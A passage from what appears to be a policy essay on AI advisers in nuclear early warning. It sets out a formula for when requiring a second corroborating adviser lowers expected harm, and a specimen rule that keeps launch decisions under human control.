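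The roundtable did not recommend a ban. Participants thought the issue shouldn't be framed as being for or against AI, since parts of the nuclear system already use it. A ban in the warning centre also wouldn't keep AI-written intelligence from reaching the president by other routes. The roundtable report offers a more workable restriction, under which a command that introduces a tool for routine work can't give it a more sensitive role without a new review, new tests and new authorisation.

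### Where the positions disagree

People disagree partly because they have different channels in mind. Someone thinking of a satellite and a radar will expect a second channel to add a great deal, but there is good reason to doubt this for two language models that read the same intelligence.

The positions also differ on which error is worse. Suppose a leader acts on every alarm that satisfies the rule. Let p be each adviser's false-alarm rate, m the share of attacks each one misses, and q the chance of an attack before any alarm. Requiring a second adviser reduces expected harm if:

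harm of a missed warning ÷ harm of a false alarm < p(1 − p)(1 − q) / (m(1 − m)q)

In a crisis where the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the running example's 1% and 5% error rates make the second adviser worth requiring unless a missed warning would be more than about 21 times as bad as a launch on a false alarm. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 20,800.

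Error correlation doesn't appear in this formula. If it is equally strong for false alarms and missed attacks, it reduces the benefit and the harm of adding a second adviser by the same proportion, so it affects how much the second adviser helps but not whether it helps. Correlation can affect whether the second adviser helps if both advisers share a bias towards reporting attacks, because the second will then block fewer of the first one's false alarms.

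For a country whose submarines would survive a first strike, a missed warning is very unlikely to be 21 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country that expects to lose its whole arsenal might weigh the two errors differently.

If confirmation always arrives too late to act on, the rule prevents every false launch but also misses every attack, and the crisis figure falls from 21 to about 1. The United States would be close to this position in a submarine attack. Winnefeld's delayed order strengthens the case for requiring corroboration, because a missed warning does less harm if the country can still respond later.

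### A specimen rule for the satellite alarm

Under the sample rule in the table, the AI adviser in the opening scenario could brief the president but wouldn't count as a channel, because it already combines satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence. Two narrower advisers would supply the channels. The last column shows which parts of the rule have precedents and which are new.

| Part | Requirement | Precedent |
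|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each channel reports whether missiles are in flight, how many and from where, and recommends nothing | US practice of separating attack assessment from war-fighting |
| Raw data | One adviser reads only satellite data, the other only radar data, and officers can see both feeds | Dual phenomenology; SAC's direct feed in 1980; the NRC's independent displays |
| Separation | The advisers have different base models and share no network, power supply or maintenance tools | NRC criteria for hardware and tools; the rule on base models is new |
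| Sealed answers | Nobody sees either assessment until both are in or time runs out, and an officer first records a judgement from the raw data | New as a warning rule |
| Error overlap | The advisers never raise a false alarm together on 3,850 past events, and repeat the test after every update | New |
| Time limit | Each adviser has 30 seconds once its sensor can observe the threat, and a late answer counts as missing | Message deadlines in Lamport and colleagues' method; the figure is new |
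| Disagreement | No immediate launch | Airbus pairs that shut down when they disagree |

If two advisers never raise a false alarm together on 3,850 representative events, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of joint false alarms is below 0.08%. A pair with independent errors and false-alarm rates of 1% each would pass this test about 68% of the time, while a pair with the same rates but an error correlation of 0.3 would almost never pass. Some good pairs would therefore fail, which is acceptable for a rule about nuclear launch. Past events wouldn't include an enemy's best forgery, so testers would also have to stage attacks on both channels. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and the staged attacks should include those conditions too.

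The sealed answers must not hold up precautions. A raw alarm from either sensor would be enough to move the president to safety and send bomber crews to their aircraft. Take-off would need one adviser's report and an officer's agreement, because an enemy might see the bombers leave. The president could give a delayed order on the same evidence, but it would take effect only after confirmed nuclear explosions. Only an immediate missile launch would require both channels. The 1980 rules for bomber crews also allowed easily reversed steps on weaker evidence, but these particular thresholds are new.

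In the satellite alarm, the president would start moving at once. About five minutes later, the missiles should have risen into the radar's view. If the radar was working and detected nothing, the channels would disagree and the rule would forbid an immediate launch. If the radar was broken, its channel would count as missing, and the rule would still forbid an immediate launch. If both advisers reported matching missiles, the president would still have to decide whether to respond, with about 15 minutes left if the missiles were land-based.

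An American president has sole authority to order a launch, so the rule would work only if the president adopted it in advance, and the president could still set it aside. In a submarine attack, following the rule would probably mean waiting for the first explosions. A president unwilling to accept that should decide on an exception before any alarm, when there is time to examine what evidence it would require.
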